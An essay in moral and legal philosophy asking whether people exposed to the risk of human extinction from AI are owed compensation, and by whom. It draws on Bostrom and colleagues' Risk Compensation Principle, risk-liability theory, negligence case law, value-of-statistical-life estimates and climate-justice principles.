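# Who owes compensation for the risk of human extinction from AI

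## The claim that exposed people are owed compensation

Some AI researchers and philosophers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction. If they are right, the companies and governments that build it expose everyone alive to a risk of death, including billions of people who have no part in the work and no say over it. Several writers on AI governance have concluded that people exposed to this risk should be compensated for it with a share of what the technology produces if it turns out well.

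"Owe" is a moral word here. A company owes a villager compensation if it would wrong her by not paying, even if no court could make it pay. It could also be legally liable, meaning a court could order it to pay, without owing her anything in the moral sense.

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a book chapter that first circulated in 2016 and took its present form in 2018. They define superintelligence as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities. They assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence is coming, and ask what good policy would then look like. They look for features of the situation that should lead people to similar conclusions from many moral starting points, without defending a particular moral theory. One of those features is how the risk is spread.

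### The girl in the village

A risk externality is a risk that an activity imposes on people outside it and that its operator does not pay for. A chemical plant that might explode imposes one on its neighbours, and the arrival of superintelligence would impose one on everybody. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but still bears her share of the risk. They say fairness therefore requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

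The example leaves her exposure as almost the only reason to pay her. She is not an investor or a customer, she did not take a salary in exchange for the danger, and she cannot have consented to a project she does not know exists. The claim also covers people less innocent than she is. The "exposed people" include at least all humans alive when the dangerous transition occurs, so an engineer at an AI company is one of them.

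According to the chapter, an actor should want compensation for the girl only to the extent that fairness is already part of that actor's standards. The chapter's claim is also only for "a reasonable degree" of compensation or benefit-sharing, which could be much less than full compensation.

Bostrom and colleagues then generalise the point into the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activities. The compensation is for "probabilistic harm", roughly the size of the harm weighted by its chance of happening. The principle matters most where nobody could fully compensate the victim after the event, for example because the victim is dead or the perpetrator lacks the money or insurance.

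The usual way to deal with dangerous activities is to wait for harm and then make someone pay for it. Extinction would leave no one to claim compensation and no one to pay it, so exposed people can be compensated only before the disaster or if it never happens.

That timing affects the amount. Suppose the chance of extinction is *p*, that she would count her death as a loss of size *L*, and that she receives a payment *B* only if humanity survives. Her expected loss is *pL* and her expected payment is (1 − *p*)*B*, so she breaks even when *B* = *pL*/(1 − *p*). With a 10% risk, *B* must be a ninth of *L*. With a 50% risk it must equal *L*, the whole value she puts on her life. The chapter contains no such formula, and it is far from clear that anyone can put a figure on *L*. Still, the arithmetic helps to explain why people who take the risk seriously look to very large gains as the source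 of payment. (Whether a pure risk, a chance of harm considered apart from any harm that follows, calls for compensation at all is a separate dispute.)

In a footnote to the principle, Bostrom and colleagues warn policymakers not to apply it in a way that unduly discourages useful risk-taking, such as experiments and innovation. Suppose a research project imposes a risk worth 1 on outsiders, gives them benefits worth 5, and leaves its operator a profit of 0.5. Without intervention, the operator goes ahead and outsiders gain 4 on balance. If the operator has to pay for the risk but receives nothing for the benefits, the project loses 0.5 and stops. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that charging for bad side effects without rewarding good ones could produce worse incentives than doing neither. An AI company could fairly cite this footnote in its own defence, since it too will say that most of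 the benefits of its work go to other people.

### A debt and not a gift

The same chapter also offers quite different reasons for sharing the gains widely. One is that sharing works as insurance. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where, and most people would prefer a guaranteed modest share to a small chance of an enormous one, so agreeing in advance to spread the winnings would suit nearly everyone. Another is that generosity becomes cheap as wealth grows. If world output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, 5% of it would give every person $40,000 a year. Bostrom and colleagues argue that at that level of wealth, the most important thing is that the rich give at least something.

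Under the argument from risk, the girl is owed compensation because somebody exposed her to risk. The arguments from insurance and generosity don't make her a creditor. Insurance rests on an agreement that people have reason to make, and generosity requires only a sufficiently rich donor. The argument from risk gives her a stronger claim, since a creditor does not have to wait for anyone to feel generous, but unlike the other two it requires someone who owes her.

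### How the stars come into it

The benefits to be shared include most of the reachable universe. Bostrom and colleagues expect that within some years of superintelligence, civilisation could build self-replicating probes that travel between galaxies, and they estimate that between 10^18 and 10^20 stars are reachable. These "cosmic resources", meaning matter and energy beyond Earth, might support something like 10^35 human lives. If the stars were divided equally among the roughly eight billion people now alive, each person would receive between 125 million and 12.5 billion.

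Plans for dividing space resources have moved from footnotes into policy scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents its *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction, and includes an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions that the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that policymakers in Washington would balk at descriptions of the type of auction used to allocate galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique of the plan, describes a design in which people receive claims on space resources and may then sell them.

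None of this is settled, and *On owning galaxies* questions whether human property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists delaying decisions about space as one way to keep humanity's options open.

The form of payment matters for the girl's claim. If she receives a yearly income out of current production, people born later lose little, because they can draw on the production of their own time. If she receives permanent title to part of a finite stock, people born later can have that part only if she gives it, sells it or leaves it to them. She might never leave it to anyone, because Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that technology would remove the limits of biological ageing not long after superintelligence arrives. Her title could be enforced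 for just as long. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses a suggestion from the AI 2040 supplement that every colonising probe should carry a superintelligent guardian to stop colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. The guardian would enforce the original division even against a settler born a million years from now, who had no part in it.

Compensation can be used to argue that a claim to share in the benefits should become a claim to priority over later generations. People born after the transition never faced the chance of dying in it, so if shares are compensation for exposure, they are owed none. The exposed people would collect first, and everyone else would divide the remainder on some other basis, much as an estate pays its creditors before its heirs.

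This goes well beyond the 2018 text, which asks only that exposed people get "some share". That text's summary of the requirement covers anyone whom the transition could negatively affect, whether or not they are alive at the time, which leaves room for claims by people born later. Priority also comes in degrees. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue*, the AI Futures Project has suggested releasing 10% of cosmic resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. If exposed people received all of the first release, 90% would remain for others. The objection is to the strong version, in which exposed people have first claim to as much as it takes to compensate them for their exposure.

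### The objection

An estate pays its creditors before its heirs, but it pays only the debts of the person who died. Future people could fairly say that the debt to the exposed people is somebody else's. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Whoever imposes a risk on others owes them the compensation for it.
2. Future people, meaning those born after the period of danger, did not impose the risk of extinction from AI.
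3. A prior claim for exposed people on resources that future people would otherwise share makes future people bear the cost of the compensation.
4. The prior claim therefore collects the debt from people who do not owe it. It is addressed to the wrong debtor.

Someone who accepts every step of the objection can still believe that the girl in the village has a full-strength claim to compensation, and that AI companies and governments are behaving badly by not meeting it. The objection only rules out making people who do not exist yet pay for it.

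It is hard to deny that future people are innocent of the risk, but the steps before and after that one are disputed. The statement that a prior claim makes future people pay depends on the words "would otherwise share". If future people have no claim on the stars to begin with, giving the stars to someone else takes nothing from them, so the step needs some view about who owns cosmic resources. The opening premise, that the risk imposer is the one who owes, is only one of several answers philosophers have given to the question of who should pay for a shared danger.

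Those answers come mainly from the ethics of climate change. As *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* reports, the field has largely converged on three principles:

- **The polluter-pays principle.** Those who cause a harm or a risk should bear its cost, in proportion to their contribution. For AI this points at the companies that build the systems, at their investors, and at governments that fund or permit the work.
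- **The beneficiary-pays principle.** Those who gain from a harmful or risky activity should bear its cost to the extent that they gained, even if they did not cause it. Future people who inherit a successful transition could be the largest beneficiaries of all.
- **The ability-to-pay principle.** Those with the most resources should bear the cost, whoever caused it. The richest parties might be the owners of AI companies, or they might be later generations, if growth goes as Bostrom and colleagues imagine.

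The objection's first premise is the polluter-pays principle applied to risk. Anyone who prefers one of the other two principles can reject it without claiming that future people did anything wrong. Charging later generations also has precedent in the climate literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* records the view that people living now should cut emissions hard but may pass some of the cost on to their successors, and Mintz-Woo discusses a proposed World Climate Bank as a means of compensation between generations. Caney (2009) gives the polluter-pays principle an important role but argues that it has three limitations and needs revising. The objection therefore needs an argument for its first premise, which so far rests only on a strong intuition.

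### Who is owed, who owes, and what is used to pay

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three questions as one: who is owed compensation, who owes it, and whose property it should come from. Suppose a delivery van knocks down a garden wall. The householder is owed compensation, the delivery company owes it, and it comes from the company's money. Each of these facts needs its own justification. Even if the householder's claim is beyond doubt, it does not entitle the company to settle by handing over a strip of the neighbour's garden, even if that garden is very large and the neighbour would hardly notice the loss.

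The climate literature separates its questions in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes who should act from who should bear the cost. For example, a poor country might be the right one to switch to clean technology while richer countries should pay for it. The encyclopedia also discusses whether the duty falls on states, firms or individuals. The same separation is useful for AI, because a government could be the right body to organise payments to exposed people without owing the money itself.

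Bostrom and colleagues say explicitly that compensation is owed to at least everyone alive at the transition. They give a partial answer about what would fund it, which is a share of the benefits if things turn out well. They don't say directly who owes it, and their hints conflict. The Risk Compensation Principle mentions a "perpetrator" who may lack funds or insurance, which suggests that the perpetrator would normally pay and that the principle covers cases where this fails. They also assume in the footnote about incentives that the cost falls on whoever runs the risky activity. But compensation paid out of the benefits would come from whoever holds them, and after a successful transition that could be almost anyone, including people born centuries later.

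A reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, restates the idea as a rule for when "you force someone to take a risk", which implies that someone imposes the risk. The original describes only a girl who receives a share of the risk and ought to receive a share of the benefits. It doesn't identify who owes her those benefits, and until someone does, she has no particular person or group to claim them from.

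## Whether being exposed to risk creates a debt

Exposing people to the risk of extinction from AI seems to create no debt, whether or not extinction happens. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. If humanity survives, the people who were exposed to the risk are unhurt and possibly much richer than they would otherwise have been.

Most claims for compensation start from an injury. A woman who has never heard of AI can base her claim only on being exposed to the risk, since she has lost no sleep over the danger and spent no money moving house to escape it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a pure risk harms the person who bears it, whether it wrongs her, and whether either would entitle her to money. An act can wrong someone without harming him, as when a trespasser crosses a farmer's field and leaves no mark.

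### Paying for the risk itself

The philosopher David McCarthy gives the most direct argument that she has a claim. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, set out his view and defend it against legal philosophers who reject it. They start from what they call the simple picture of negligence, in which people have a right that others not expose them to certain risks, and anyone who violates that right and thereby causes harm must pay for the harm. McCarthy drops the requirement that harm occur. He holds that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, and that, other things being equal, whoever infringes a right must compensate its holder, so the debt arises as soon as the risk is imposed.

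Nobody bills a driver who ran a red light and hit nothing, so a debt for risk alone sounds odd. McCarthy answers that compensation for risk can take several forms. Suppose a builder exposes a shopkeeper to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100. The builder could pay $10 now, which is a "direct payment", or guarantee to repay the $100 if the shopkeeper loses it, which McCarthy calls a "natural lottery". The guarantee leaves the shopkeeper's prospects as good as before, so it compensates him fully even if he never collects. If that is right, negligence law already compensates everyone whom careless drivers endanger, although drivers pay only when they hit someone.

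A guarantee is useless against extinction, since nobody would be left to honour it. Waiting for harm before paying works better for risks that harm a predictable number of people. A factory that imposes a 1-in-1,000 risk of fatal illness on a million people will kill about 1,000 of them, and if it pays for those deaths, it pays roughly what the whole risk was worth. But extinction kills either everyone or no one, so a company that waits for the harm before paying will never pay anything. The other schemes that Handfield and Pisciotta discuss also pay out only after an injury, so direct payment is the only option left.

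They favour direct payment in a similar case, borrowed from McCarthy. Jones visits a hospital where scientists running an experiment accidentally expose her to radiation. The exposure slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer, and no one will know for some time whether she has it. If a court waits and she falls ill, no sum is likely to make up for her death. Before the accident, though, she might have accepted so small a risk for a modest payment. Paying her that amount now comes closer to compensating her than anything a court could do later. The girl is in much the same position, except that Jones could leave a claim to her family.

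Handfield and Pisciotta are addressing people who agree that the scientists should pay Jones something even if she stays healthy. Their argument will not persuade someone who thinks the scientists owe her only an apology and free check-ups. They also concede that the simple picture probably describes actual legal practice better than McCarthy's theory does.

Handfield and Pisciotta also offer an argument from luck. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 American case, two hunters fired carelessly towards the same man and only one of them hit him. If both were equally careless, it seems arbitrary that one should owe a great deal and the other nothing. A company that risked everyone's lives but did no harm would resemble the hunter who missed. Handfield and Pisciotta admit that the argument, put this way, assumes what it needs to prove, but they think it has enough force to make alternatives worth considering.

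McCarthy's theory also needs a way to decide which risks count, since nearly everything people do endangers somebody slightly. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest borrowing a baseline from negligence law, under which nobody counts as having imposed a risk if nobody behaves carelessly. They call this something of a legal fiction. With this baseline, an AI company could argue that it owes nothing because it takes every precaution its competitors take. But Handfield and Pisciotta also think that normal practice can be too lax, and they cite the philosopher Douglas Husak's suggestion that driving an SUV without a compelling reason puts other people in unacceptable danger, however common it is. An industry could probably defend itself by pointing to normal practice if that practice had a one in a billion chance of killing everyone, but hardly if the chance were 10%. Whether exposure creates a debt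 therefore depends on the size of the risk and on what the company could have done to reduce it.

The benefits of AI raise a different problem. On McCarthy's theory, compensation should leave the exposed person with prospects as good as she would have had without the exposure. But AI might also improve the girl's prospects. If a project gives her a 1% chance of dying young and a 99% chance of a long and wealthy life, she may be better off on balance, and there may be nothing to compensate. Her defenders can reply that she never consented to the exchange, and that a surgeon who operates on a patient without asking wrongs her even if the operation helps. This establishes that she has a complaint, but not how much money she is owed for it. The company, however, can count only benefits that reach her, so gains to its shareholders don't reduce what it owes her.

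### Harm or wrong

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that a risk of harm is itself a harm. As Handfield and Pisciotta report it, his argument depends on what a probability is. Sometimes a probability describes how strongly the evidence supports something. Suppose the evidence suggested a 25% chance that an act would injure someone, but there was actually no chance. Perry thinks people would then say that the act had only seemed to impose a risk and had harmed nobody.

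A probability can also be a fact about the world, such as how often similar acts cause injury, and Perry thinks this is the more plausible kind of risk to count as a harm. But it is unclear which acts count as similar. Suppose someone playing Russian roulette points the gun at another person and pulls the trigger, and it doesn't fire. One in six such trigger pulls kills, but none does when the cylinder is in exactly that position. If the world is deterministic, a detailed enough description of any act puts the chance of injury at zero or one. People usually use the most detailed description they can, but then a later discovery could change whether the victim was harmed, which seems wrong.

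Treating exposure to risk as a harm is especially difficult for extinction risk from AI. There is no record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence, so estimates of the danger are judgments about evidence rather than counts of how many survived. If humanity survives, a company could say that its systems were never going to kill anyone and that a 10% estimate only reflected people's ignorance. Anyone claiming compensation for a harm would struggle to answer that argument.

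Handfield and Pisciotta accept that a risk is not a harm but argue that compensation doesn't require one. It is enough that imposing the risk was wrong, judged on the evidence available at the time. The man with the revolver did wrong even if investigators later prove that the gun could not have fired. The standard is what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts, so a reckless optimist is not excused by sincerely believing that the chance was zero. If this is right, a company that went ahead despite good evidence of danger would still have done wrong even if humanity survived. People exposed to the risk therefore have a much stronger claim if they complain of a wrong rather than a harm.

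But a wrong does not automatically create a duty to pay compensation. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, argues that imposing a risk and imposing a harm are the same conduct seen at different times. That supports judging the company before anyone knows the outcome. But she also argues that whether to allow a risky activity and who should bear its costs are separate questions. Someone could conclude that a company was wrong to impose a 10% risk of extinction and that the right response was to stop it, not to make it pay. To show that the company owes compensation, Handfield and Pisciotta still need McCarthy's premise that infringing a right creates a duty to compensate.

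Other philosophers have looked for a harm in the exposure itself. John Oberdiek argues that the harm is a loss of autonomy. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, discusses Oberdiek's example of a person who doesn't notice that someone has fired a gun at him. The bullet passes just beside his head and leaves him unhurt, but for a moment he was less free to move safely, since one step to the left would have killed him.

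Extinction risk doesn't fit Oberdiek's account very well. The bullet makes only one direction deadly, whereas a risk of extinction makes everything the girl could do slightly more dangerous, so it doesn't close off any particular choice. Oberdiek's defenders could say that it makes all her long-term plans less secure. That is true, but it comes close to saying that the risk harms her because she might die, and the appeal to autonomy was supposed to explain why that possibility is itself a harm.

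Placani thinks that Oberdiek's account fails to explain what is wrong even in the case of the gun. A person in a coma has little freedom of movement to lose, but shooting at her is still a serious wrong. On Placani's account, someone who sets out to harm another person treats her as a target and so damages her interest in dignity, whether or not the bullet hits. Dignity is on Perry's own list of basic interests, so this account also answers Perry's further argument that only setbacks to basic interests are harms and that the interest in avoiding risk merely derives from the interest in avoiding injury.

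But Placani's main argument covers only people who impose a risk because they want the harm to happen. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on the course of a drag race to make it more exciting. Martin wants the danger but would be devastated by an accident. An AI company is even further from her central case, because it presumably doesn't want the danger at all. Placani accepts that reckless or negligent risks can also damage dignity, but she doesn't work out which ones do.

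Someone could extend Placani's argument to say that a company that presses ahead treats billions of strangers as if their lives didn't count. That would be fair to say of a company that ignored the danger, but not of one that spent heavily on reducing it. Even where it is fair, an affront to dignity doesn't obviously grow with the probability of death. A 10% risk may be no more insulting than a 5% risk, although on McCarthy's theory it calls for about twice the payment. Placani's argument might therefore give the girl a claim to something, but it is a poor basis for a claim to galaxies.

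The legal scholar Glen Robinson offered another argument that exposed people have lost something. Courts sometimes compensate patients whose doctors have deprived them of a chance of recovery. If losing a chance of something good deserves compensation, he argued, so does gaining a chance of something bad. Vincent rejects the comparison in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*. She imagines a person in a room with four doors, one leading to safety and the others to hungry lions. Locking the safe door makes the person's death certain, while unlocking another lion's door only makes a fatal choice more likely.

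Handfield and Pisciotta, responding to a similar distinction by the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, say that the two descriptions are interchangeable, because raising someone's chance of cancer from 10% to 15% also lowers her chance of escaping it from 90% to 85%. They seem to be right about the arithmetic, and Vincent's example works only because the locked door was the sole way out. But Vincent's point is persuasive when applied to survivors. Someone who has walked out of the room safely still has everything she had before, and only survivors could collect compensation after the danger of extinction has passed.

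### What courts do about exposure without injury

*Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) reports that under both English and American law, a claimant in negligence has to prove actual harm, and that exposure to a risk is not enough, however foreseeable and unreasonable the risk was.

English judges apply this strictly. Workers whose employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos had previously won damages for pleural plaques, a thickening around the lungs that causes no symptoms but shows that fibres have entered the body. The House of Lords ended this in *Rothwell* (2007). According to the summary by Global Health Rights, a database of court decisions, the court held that neither the plaques, nor the risk of future illness, nor anxiety about that risk counted as damage. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords had already refused damages to a patient who said that a doctor's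 negligence had reduced his chance of recovery. Even in *Barker v Corus*, where the court divided damages according to the risk each employer had created, the workers had already developed cancer.

A change in the body can count as an injury without causing symptoms. In *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered workers who had become sensitised to platinum salts. They felt well, but had to avoid further exposure because it could set off an allergic reaction. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports that the court held the sensitisation to be an injury because it had reduced their capacity for work and left them significantly worse off. The girl in the village could not use this ruling, because AI has not changed her body and she can do everything she could do before.

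American law has more exceptions, but none would help her. Adar and Perry describe the case of Michael Buckley, a railway pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected his claims for the fear of cancer and the cost of medical monitoring. In 2008 the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a smoker's claim that cigarettes had increased her risk of lung cancer. Some American courts award damages for monitoring, serious emotional distress or a lost chance of recovery, but they look for some loss other than the risk itself. The girl has no fear, since she doesn't know about the danger, and there is nothing for a doctor to monitor.

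The US Supreme Court dealt with unrealised risk more generally in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had put alerts on the files of people whose names matched names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It compared only names, so many of the alerts were wrong. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw, the class had 8,185 members. During the period at issue, TransUnion sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, while the files of the other 6,332 stayed inside the company.

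By five votes to four, the court held that only the 1,853 could sue for damages over the inaccurate files. The rest had faced a risk that TransUnion would send out the false alerts, but according to the official summary, as reproduced by the law firm Severson, they had not shown that the risk came true or that exposure to it had itself harmed them. TransUnion persuaded the court that the risk of future harm alone is not a concrete harm in a suit for damages.

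Under the same ruling, people exposed to a risk can seek an injunction, an order to stop the dangerous conduct, if the harm is imminent and substantial enough. In principle, a federal court might therefore hear people who sued to halt a dangerous AI project, but refuse to hear the same people if they survived it and then sued for money.

*TransUnion*'s limits on who may sue in federal court rest on the Constitution, so Congress cannot avoid them simply by passing a law that lets every American sue AI companies for exposing them to risk. Congress could still tax the companies and distribute the money. Large groups also face a practical difficulty, because they must show concrete harm to each member. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court adopts robust view of Article III standing limitations in TransUnion* (2021), written by lawyers who defend companies, expected this requirement to make class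 actions much harder for plaintiffs.

Adar and Perry want to abolish the harm requirement in negligence. They argue that the law is inconsistent because people breach their duty not to expose others to unreasonable risk as soon as they act carelessly, but the victim has no remedy unless harm follows. They would let people sue over the exposure itself. Courts could then order the defendant to stop, award a token sum to recognise the wrong, make the defendant hand over money saved by skipping precautions, or, in outrageous cases, award punitive damages. Another possible remedy is "risk-based damages", which would roughly equal the harm multiplied by its probability.

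Of the remedies in the proposal, that last one comes closest to what exposed people are said to deserve, but Adar and Perry are wary of it. They see its main purpose as deterrence, and they warn that if a defendant exposed a great many people, paying each of them could overwhelm the courts. A claim by the whole human race would be the extreme case. The law's reluctance is therefore partly practical and doesn't prove that the girl has no moral claim, but she would need something other than a negligence suit to collect.

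### What the risk would cost

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, an advocacy page about deterring dangerous AI development, bases a simple estimate on the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to decide how much to spend on safety. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. According to the page, US agencies use values between about $7 million and $14 million.

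At $10 million per life, a 1% risk of death for 8.2 billion people comes to about $820 trillion, or $100,000 per person. The total is roughly seven years of the world's current economic output. Extinction Bounties calls this kind of figure a lower bound because it leaves out future generations. Leaving them out is correct here, since exposed people are claiming for the danger to their own lives.

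The page concludes that such sums are far too large to impose on people or companies, and suggests that a fine of around $1 million, repeated as often as daily, would be enough to deter AI researchers. That may be true, but a fine chosen to outweigh what the researcher gains from the work doesn't help to set compensation, which has to match what the girl stands to lose.

The $100,000 is also what she should receive if the payment comes in advance. If she is paid only if humanity survives, the formula in the previous section, *B* = *pL*/(1 − *p*), gives about $101,000 for a 1% risk and $1.11 million for a 10% risk, with *L* at $10 million. The yearly income of $40,000 that Bostrom and colleagues imagine would cover the smaller sum in about two and a half years and the larger one in about 28, ignoring interest.

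These figures depend on *L* staying the same however large the risk is, which is doubtful. Agencies base the value of a statistical life on small risks, such as those people accept in ordinary jobs. A worker who would take $1,000 for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death might refuse $1 million for a 10% chance, and hardly anyone would accept $10 million for certain death. Extra money also benefits people less the more they have, so each increase in the payment does less to make up for the risk.

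A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a woman has lifetime wealth *W* of $2 million. She rates being dead at 0 and being alive at 1 − *k*/*W*, where *k* is $333,333. Her current life rates 0.833, and no amount of money could raise it above 1. For very small risks, she behaves as if her life were worth $10 million. To accept a risk *p* of death, she needs a payment *B*, received if she survives, that satisfies (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*/(*W* + *B*)) = 1 − *k*/*W*.

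| Chance of extinction | Payment if *L* stays at $10 million | Payment this woman needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101,000 | $106,000 |
| 10% | $1.11 million | $2.5 million |
| 15% | $1.76 million | $15 million |
| 20% | $2.5 million | No amount is enough |

For her, the limit is one in six. Above that, no amount of money she would get if she survived can make up for the chance that she won't. A different formula would move the limit, but anyone whose life money can improve only up to a point will have one. This is a problem for the argument from Jones, which worked because Jones might have accepted her small risk for a price. If the risk is so large that no price would have been acceptable, the girl has a stronger complaint, but money can't fully compensate her.

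Extinction also differs from the risks behind the agencies' figures because it would kill people's children too. A miner who takes danger money usually expects his children to outlive him if something goes wrong, so $10 million probably doesn't include what he would demand for the risk to them.

Finally, the $10 million figure is for Americans. People in poorer countries spend less on safety because they have less to spend, so some analysts scale the value of a statistical life to national income. Income per person in Azerbaijan is less than a tenth of the American level. If the value of a life were scaled in proportion, the girl would receive less than $10,100 for a 1% risk, while an American would receive $101,000.

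The argument for scaling compensation to income is that a payment should restore a person's prospects as she would judge them, and $101,000 would do far more than that for a poor family. The argument against it is that the girl and the American face the same chance of losing the same thing, and the lower figure reflects only how little money she has. This objection is stronger here than for ordinary safety spending. A poor country has to pay for a safer road out of its own income. The girl, however, has been put at risk by other people, and the proposal is to pay her from the proceeds if they succeed, so her family's present income doesn't limit what she can be paid. Bostrom and colleagues say that her share of the benefits should be commensurate with her share of the risk, and her share of the risk is the same as an American's.

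## Why charge those who impose the risk and not future people

Suppose the girl in the village is owed $101,000, the figure for a 1% risk. According to the objection, whoever put her at risk should pay it. This is the polluter-pays principle from environmental policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended it in 1972 and again in 1974, and the European Union passed a directive affirming it in 2004. In an early article on climate justice, Caney explains its appeal with the everyday example that someone who spills rubbish on the street should clean it up.

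Caney also distinguishes two versions of the principle. In the first, a polluter pays for the damage its own act caused. In the second, polluters as a group pay for the damage they caused together, each in proportion to its contribution. The second version is needed for AI because several companies and governments contribute to the danger, and nobody may ever be able to tell which of them added which part.

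### Responsibility, deterrence and fairness

In a later handbook chapter, *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, Caney traces the principle to the idea that people should answer for their own choices. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls accept that idea only where people start with a fair share of resources and opportunities. Someone who burns coal because he can't afford any other fuel has little choice. The people who run AI companies could easily have earned a living another way, so they don't have that excuse. People born after the danger has passed will have made no choice about it.

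In *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?*, Mintz-Woo and Leroux (2021) use incentives to justify charging those who cause harm. People who don't bear all the effects of their actions tend to act in ways that are worse for society, so making them pay for the harm they cause should lead to better decisions. Suppose a company expects to make $50 billion from a project that imposes a risk worth $200 billion on outsiders. If the company has to pay for the risk, it will drop the project or look for a safer design. If people born in 2300 have to pay instead, the company will go ahead, because it still expects to make the $50 billion.

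A charge gives a company an incentive to be careful only if the company expects it, so one first announced after the transition would come too late. Deterrence is also no reason to give the money to the girl, because a fine paid to the treasury would make the company just as careful. Mintz-Woo and Leroux note that on the standard economic view, the revenue from such charges can go wherever it does the most good.

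Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, connects the payer to the victim by arguing that people have a right to compensation for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks greater than, and different in kind from, those they impose in return. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who don't endanger him in any comparable way, so he should pay if he crashes into a house. Two pilots flying near each other impose the same risk on each other, so neither should have to pay for a collision unless he flew carelessly.

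In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case, water from a landowner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay, although he was entitled to build the reservoir and it was his contractors who had been careless. The legal scholar George Fletcher thinks the case would have gone the other way in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common and neighbours exposed one another to the risk of flooding. In a Minnesota case from 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm. The court agreed that leaving the dock would have been foolhardy, but still made the ship's owner pay $500 for damage to it.

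In both cases the defendant was allowed to take the risk and had to pay anyway. Fletcher explains this with a principle of equal security, under which everyone has a right to roughly the same protection from risk, and compensation stands in for that protection when someone takes it away. On the rival view, which he calls the paradigm of reasonableness, victims get nothing if the benefits of the activity outweigh its risks. Fletcher (1986) later described his own view as Kantian and the rival as utilitarian. The difference matters for AI because a company will probably argue that its work is worth the danger. On Fletcher's view, a company that is right about this may go ahead but must still pay the people it injures.

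The girl is like the homeowner. Rival AI companies are more like the two pilots, so they would owe each other little. An engineer who helps build the systems is a harder case, because she bears the risk and also helps create it. Bostrom and colleagues want compensation for everyone alive at the transition, but Fletcher's principle would probably support compensating a narrower group.

Future people cannot endanger the girl, but people alive now can endanger future people, for example by handling the transition so badly that the damage lasts for centuries. If reciprocity is the test, the present generation can have no claims against future people, though future people might have claims against it.

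Fletcher is writing about injuries, and a survivor of the transition may have none, so his principle has to be combined with McCarthy's view that imposing a risk infringes a right even if no harm follows. The two fit together fairly well, since the girl loses her equal share of security whether or not disaster comes, but combining them goes beyond what Fletcher claims.

The other difficulty is that reciprocity may not be what matters. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral rationale for relying on reciprocity and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. The first strongly favours charging those who impose the risk, because future people could not have avoided it, but the second favours this less, because future people might benefit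 enormously from AI.

### Whether Caney's limits apply to AI

Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, describes three problems that the polluter-pays principle can't solve in climate policy: some polluters are dead, some are poor, and some warming may have natural causes. He separately considers the objection that some polluters didn't know they were doing harm, which he thinks doesn't defeat the principle.

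None of the danger from AI would exist if people didn't build it, so nobody has to work out how much of it is due to natural causes.

Climate policy faces a serious problem because many past emitters are dead and can't be charged. Even there the problem is limited, since Caney cites figures showing that half of the carbon released since 1751 had been released since the mid-1970s. The AI industry is much younger, and most of the people responsible for dangerous systems would probably still be alive when compensation was due. If AI ended ageing, as Bostrom and colleagues think plausible, the people who owe the girl compensation could live as long as she does.

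Companies and states also outlast their members. In *Compensation Duties*, Mintz-Woo (2023) reports the worry that a group's duties ultimately belong to its individual members and so end when they die. This worry has little force while those members are alive. However, a company can still be dissolved before anyone collects compensation, which is a good reason to collect it early.

To consider whether ignorance excuses people from paying, Caney imagines that stepping on a certain spot hurts people on the other side of the world. It would be unfair to charge someone who stepped there and could not have known. But if stepping there also benefited him, Caney thinks it would be fair to charge him up to the amount he gained. He rejects unlimited strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused whether or not one was careless, because it ignores the interests of the people who have to pay. According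 to the handbook chapter, the philosopher Henry Shue is less worried about those people. He says that it may be unfair to punish people for effects they couldn't foresee, but that making them bear the cost is not punishment.

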